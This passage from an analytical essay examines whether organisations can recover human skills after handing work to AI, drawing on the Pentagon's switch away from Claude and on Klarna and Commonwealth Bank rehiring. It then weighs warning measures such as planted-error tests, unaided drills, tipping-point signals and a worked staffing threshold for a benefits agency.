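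Replacing one AI with another still caused problems like those of a handback. Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon's Maven intelligence and targeting system, had to rebuild parts of its software because they depended on instructions written with Anthropic's tools. Developers lost automated assistants they had built to search data. Some staff delayed the change because they preferred Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Policy feedback would predict this kind of resistance, and the department overcame it in months. As with GPT-4o, however, users who lost one model received another.

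The civilian agencies are harder to learn from because the courts intervened. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a district judge first halted the measures and then, in late August, ruled most of them illegal. By then some agencies had begun to stop using Claude and others had done nothing. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a month later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting of Anthropic.

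### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have gone further than the Pentagon and put people back into jobs they had given to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that its emphasis on cutting costs had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. But Klarna kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, so AI was doing more of the function after the rehiring than before.

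Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to a real reversal. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant, apologised, and offered to let the 45 employees stay.

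Both cases are evidence that companies are sometimes willing to reverse a decision about AI. They are weaker evidence on whether people can recover a lost skill, because the bank's employees had been doing the job only weeks earlier and Klarna could hire from a large supply of people with customer service experience. As with production lines, the record leaves out reversals that companies decided not to attempt.

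The bank noticed its mistake within weeks because customers kept calling and someone had to answer. AccComp's accountants had no such signal, because their software did the work correctly for years. The first outside sign of trouble came after the software was gone, when the tax office and clients asked questions.

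## Which criteria can give warning in time

AccComp's managers could have learned of the problem years earlier by asking an accountant to work out one client's depreciation by hand. Not every criterion for irreversibility is so easy to test. A useful warning measure has to reveal trouble while the AI is still working well and there is time to act. It also helps if the measure is hard to manipulate for people who want a reassuring result.

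In this table, lead time means how long before the crossing point the measure would show trouble. The entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Quantity | Unit | Data source | Likely error | Lead time | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Reconstitution time against the tolerable wait | Weeks | Drills, training records | Too short, sometimes by years | None, unless projected forward | Easy: lengthen the tolerable wait |
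| People | Practitioners against those needed to serve and teach | People | Staff lists, logs of unaided work, tests | Too high, if some have lost the skill | About one training period, if the threshold includes a reserve | Easy with job titles, hard with tests |
| Scale | Staff needed for the minimum service | People | Case counts, timed samples | Too high, if some cases could wait | Years, if volume grows steadily | Moderate: redefine the minimum service |
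| Political cost | Cost of reversal against what decision-makers would accept | Money per year | Budgets, votes, polls | Unknown until they decide | Almost none | Very easy: promises are free |
| Self-feeding decline | Change in practitioners or skill | People or test score per year | Recruitment records, repeated tests | Often larger than a year's change in skill | Uncertain | Hard to fake, easy to misread |

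The time criterion gives no advance warning because reconstitution time can jump. While the benefits agency has at least 375 practitioners, it can reassign them to take over urgent claims within a few days. Once it has too few to keep the wait under eight weeks, it needs recruits, and getting them takes 18 months. A manager who tracked reconstitution time would see it stay at a few days for years and then jump to 18 months.

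### What an institution can see now

An institution can count its practitioners, trainees and cases every month from records it already keeps. The number of trainees is probably the most useful of these and the easiest to overlook. The agency has 400 practitioners and no trainees, so it can already predict that it will have about 342 practitioners in 18 months, unless it rehires former staff or fewer people leave.

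A log of unaided decisions gives a better count of practitioners than a staff list, but it doesn't show how well they decided the claims. The institution needs a test to measure that and reconstitution time.

Political willingness shows only when someone sends ministers the bill.

### Testing people with planted errors

Gan and Gan describe how an organisation could test unaided skill. It would take claims it has already checked thoroughly and plant a known error in some of them. Practitioners would then look for errors in a mixture of altered and unaltered claims, sometimes with the AI's help and sometimes without it. Real errors would also work, but they may be too rare to fill a test.

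The share of errors they catch is not enough to judge them by, since someone who flags every claim catches every error. Gan and Gan therefore use the *sensitivity index*, a standard measure of how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases they flag. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. An assessor who flags 50% of faulty claims and 5% of clean ones has a *d′* of 1.645. An assessor who flags 80% of faulty claims and 30% of clean ones catches more errors but has a lower *d′*, 1.37. Someone who flags claims at random has a *d′* of 0.

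In Gan and Gan's model, the *d′*² values of independent sources of evidence add together. In their example, people catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with an automated checker, with 5% false alarms in both cases. This gives a *d′*² of 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the checker, a difference of 6.25. People without training in the task would have a *d′*² of 0.25, so the skill the organisation has to maintain is the remaining 2.46.

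The organisation should also test the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker scores 6.25 alone but adds only 4 to people's results, people may be deferring to it too much or relying on the same evidence it uses. Part of the gap can also arise because the checker gives only a pass or fail instead of a graded score. If the checker's score alone falls on a new batch of cases, it may be failing while still running, the kind of fault Shelby says firms overlook.

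These tests are less precise than they look. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of *d′* in the example is about 0.25. The variance of each *z* is roughly

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × *φ*²)

where *p* is the share flagged, *n* is the number of cases and *φ* is the height of the bell curve at that point. This gives 0.016 for the hit rate and 0.045 for the false-alarm rate. Their sum is about 0.06, and its square root is about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because people flag only about five of them and one or two more would change the score noticeably. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

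The standard error of *d′*² is about 0.8, while *d′*² falls by only 0.37 in one period of the example. A single test can therefore show that people are far from catching 90% of errors, which would take a *d′*² of 8.56, but not whether they have become slightly worse since the last test. Each test would need roughly 3,800 faulty and 3,800 clean cases for a loss of 0.37 to be twice the standard error of the difference between two tests.

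No assessor could work through that many, but the agency could pool its results. If each of its 400 practitioners assessed ten faulty and ten clean claims, the agency would have 4,000 results of each kind. This would take 40 hours per person and cost about $800,000 in pay. Differences between people would add some error to the pooled score, which could also hide the sudden individual drops that Margondai and colleagues predict.

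When a test is repeated, random error in the scores can make skill appear to fade faster than it does, so Gan and Gan recommend splitting each test into two halves and using one to correct the other. A test with planted errors measures only how well people find the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

### Drills without the AI

An unaided drill can show whether people can keep up with the work, which a detection test cannot. In the drill, an institution takes the AI away from a working team and has people provide the service. Speed matters at the agency because its 400 practitioners can decide every urgent claim only if the average claim takes no more than 2 hours 8 minutes. The average used to be 2 hours, so a slowdown of eight minutes would use up the whole margin, and a headcount would not detect it.

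The agency could start with one region and 40 practitioners. Over two weeks they would receive about 1,150 urgent claims, and they could decide about 1,230 at the old pace. The AI could process the same claims in the background, so the agency could compare the answers and step in if a claimant was about to lose out.

Gan and Gan want such exercises to use the cases that an outage would bring. If an AI fails because the work has changed, people will face unfamiliar cases. Gan and Gan also want the institution to assess whether it could cover the whole period before help arrives. For the agency that period is 18 months, and no drill will last that long. The agency would have to combine the drill results with the rate at which its staff leave, and allow for people getting tired or getting back into practice.

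The fallback also has to work under real operating pressure, when time is short and the best person to ask may be busy, as Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi argue in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025). A drill that uses volunteers, gives them a month's notice and puts the agency's best teacher in the room would mostly measure how much they can review in that time.

Liu and colleagues also propose measuring "time-to-help", the time it takes to get human expertise to someone with a difficult case. They suggest trials in which researchers remove the AI for a while or introduce controlled errors, then record whether people notice, whether help comes, and how long the team takes to restore acceptable performance. Time-to-help could plausibly rise before the service suffers, because each time an expert leaves, fewer remain to share the hard cases.

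It can also be misleadingly short. At AccComp, help was probably easy to get until the only up-to-date accountant left. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may look well coordinated when every hard case ends up with the same specialist. They suggest reviewing difficult cases afterwards to see who supplied the useful correction. The agency could also run part of its drill without that person.

Nobody yet knows what a normal time-to-help is, because Liu and colleagues propose the measure without reporting results. An institution would therefore have to compare each drill with its own earlier ones, and it should also track its ordinary performance with the AI. If output with the AI rises over several months while unaided performance falls, the fallback is getting weaker, even though routine reports look better.

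### Looking for signs of a tipping point

Park and colleagues suggest the more ambitious approach of searching measurements of human skill for statistical signs that a collapse is near. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, the valley becomes shallower as a system approaches a tipping point, and the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. This slower recovery is called *critical slowing down*.

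It should make the measurements vary more, because the ball strays further, and make each measurement more like the previous one, because the ball has moved less of the way back in between. In an agency, accuracy that once recovered within a week of a confusing rule change might now take a month. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the equations or where the tipping point lies.

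In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found 229 papers that had applied early warning signals to real data. About 68% reported success and 3% reported failure. These figures may overstate how well the signals work, because in many of the studies the researchers already knew that a collapse had happened, and journals tend to favour positive results. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on long records from nine lakes and found that most of the signals did no better than chance.

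In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed how hindsight can make a warning signal appear to have succeeded when it has not. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat evidence that would be unlikely if a suspect were innocent as proof of guilt. A description that fits few people may still match several innocent people in a large city.

One study simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a critical level. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Just before the collapse, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and a closer resemblance between successive measurements. A population usually crosses the critical level after several bad steps in a row, which can look like the slower recovery expected near a tipping point.

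Boettiger and Hastings argue that these cases should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. They reason that a population in that position would still probably have recovered, so a forecast of collapse would usually have been wrong. They recommend observing many copies of a system, including those that survive. A country with many benefits offices could do this by testing all of them regularly. If it checked only the past records of offices that had failed, it would probably find warning signs whether or not they meant anything.

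Managers would also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive setting gave warnings up to 16 days before the tipping point, with false positives above 50%. A stricter setting reduced false positives to about 10% but detected at most 65% of the real cases. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) add in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that some classes of system always produce these signals but never tip.

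Even when the method works, it seems a poor fit for delegation to AI. The theory assumes slow, steady pressure, but an agency might delegate most of its claims within a year. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) that fast changes and sudden shocks can tip a system without any slowing down beforehand, and that even a genuine signal does not show when the system will tip. The method also needs long and frequent records. Quarterly skill tests would give the agency only 20 scores in five years, each with a large error. Daily records of human decisions would be better, but there would be fewer of them as the AI takes over the work.

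### A cut-off chosen by experts

Scoring a role on a form would be much easier than any of this. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes doing this to decide whether to automate a role in the first place. An analyst scores the role from 0 to 1 on loss of tacit knowledge, loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and loss of trust. If the score for knowledge or resilience reaches 0.70, the institution keeps the human role. If the score for regulatory exposure or trust does, the institution may still use AI, but a person supervises it or makes the decision.

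For tacit knowledge, the score is

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *I* + 0.3 × *M*

where *κ* is how far people can write the work down, *I* is how hard the expertise would be to replace and *M* is how much damage errors would do.

The laboratory's own experts agreed on the weights and the cut-off. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that damage above 0.70 is more than institutions have historically been able to repair, but they provide no outcomes for roles that scored above or below it. They are comparing the method with past automation decisions and have no results yet. They show that the decisions for all their example roles would stay the same if the cut-off were up to 14% higher. Because the examples are stylised, this shows only that their scores are some way from the cut-off, and is not evidence that the cut-off is in the right place.

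An analyst's judgement can easily move a role across the threshold. If two analysts differ by one point out of five on how much expert judgement a role needs, and by one point on how well documented it is, their knowledge scores differ by about 0.07. Nobody has measured how often analysts agree. Recording that a manual backup exists lowers the resilience score by 0.10, enough to take a role from 0.75 to 0.65. The form has no field for whether anyone has tried the backup, so one of Shelby's fictional fallbacks would lower the score too.

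The method would also miss the agency's main problem. The number of practitioners does not affect the scores for knowledge or resilience. Any function that can wait 48 hours gets the lowest risk score for downtime, regardless of how long it takes to train a replacement. A separate warning applies when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time. A legal requirement for human oversight at one step can cancel this warning, possibly even if the official responsible signs whatever the AI produces.

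Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that an institution could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made to save money. They want it to keep a signed record of every change, a sensible rule for any threshold. Their proposal to schedule reviews is also useful. They assume that the knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year, so a role that passes today at 0.62 would reach 0.71 in three years, and the institution would set a date to review the role again. That rate is another expert estimate, but an institution could replace it with one based on its own records.

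### The agency's warning threshold

The agency can calculate a threshold by putting its own figures into the reserve rule. Its 400 practitioners look safe against the 375 that urgent claims require, but it has no trainees, and new ones would need 18 months. At a loss of 10% a year, it must have

375 / 0.9^1.5 ≈ 439

practitioners when training begins in order to have 375 when the recruits qualify. (The earlier figure of 435 was slightly lower because it stopped at the start of the last month of training.) If people have been leaving at a steady rate, the agency passed its warning threshold nearly 11 months ago, when it still had 64 more practitioners than the urgent service required.

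Once the agency passes the threshold, new training alone can no longer prevent a gap, though failure is not certain. In about seven months, the agency will fall below the 375 practitioners that urgent claims require, and just before the first recruits qualify it will be about 33 short, or 9%. If the AI failed during that time, the eight-week limit would give the agency some slack, and it might be able to rehire retired assessors, but it would then have little left to cover sorting, teaching or an unexpected rush of claims.

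The threshold moves a long way with the loss rate and the training lag:

| Practitioners lost per year | 9-month lag | 18-month lag | 27-month lag | 36-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 390 | 405 | 421 | 437 |
| 10% | 406 | 439 | 475 | 514 |
| 15% | 424 | 479 | 541 | 611 |
| 20% | 443 | 524 | 620 | 732 |

The agency's 400 practitioners are enough in only one of these 16 cases. Doubling the loss rate has about the same effect as doubling the lag, so an agency that times its training carefully but guesses how many people will leave may still be badly wrong. It should probably also allow for extra departures after a sudden loss, like those at AccComp.

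The lag should include the time it takes to notice the problem and agree on a response. If ministers need six months to approve the money, the threshold rises from 439 practitioners to 463. Skill loss while the AI does the work would raise it much more. With the invented skill half-life of two years used earlier, the agency would need the equivalent of about 739 fully competent practitioners. The count of 400 practitioners could also be wrong. If a test showed that 7% of them could no longer do the work, 372 would remain, already too few to decide every urgent claim.

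Trainees lower the threshold. If 40 people a year were already qualifying, the workforce would hold steady at 400 and the agency would actually have the margin of 25. To get back to 439 in 18 months, the agency would have to start about 98 trainees now, at a cost of roughly $12 million. It can spare the 33 or so teachers they would need while the AI is still deciding claims, but it could not do so after suddenly losing the AI.

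The five criteria give these verdicts on the agency today:

| Criterion | Urgent claims after a sudden loss | All claims after a sudden loss | Planned handback over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Recoverable within days | Lost, unless people can wait for years | Recoverable |
| People | Recoverable for about six more weeks | Lost | Recoverable |
| Scale | Recoverable | Lost on the present budget | Recoverable if the agency can hire 3,750 assessors |
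| Political cost | Probably recoverable, since the agency already pays these staff | Unknown, at $300 million a year | Unknown, at $300 million a year plus training |
| Self-feeding decline | Recoverable for about six more weeks | Lost, unless the agency frees people to teach | Recoverable |

The two verdicts that will change in six weeks both depend on the threshold of about 395 practitioners. A manager could work out the date of that change from the staff list and the rate of departures. The political verdicts could change with the next budget or scandal, and a manager could not predict when from any record the agency keeps.
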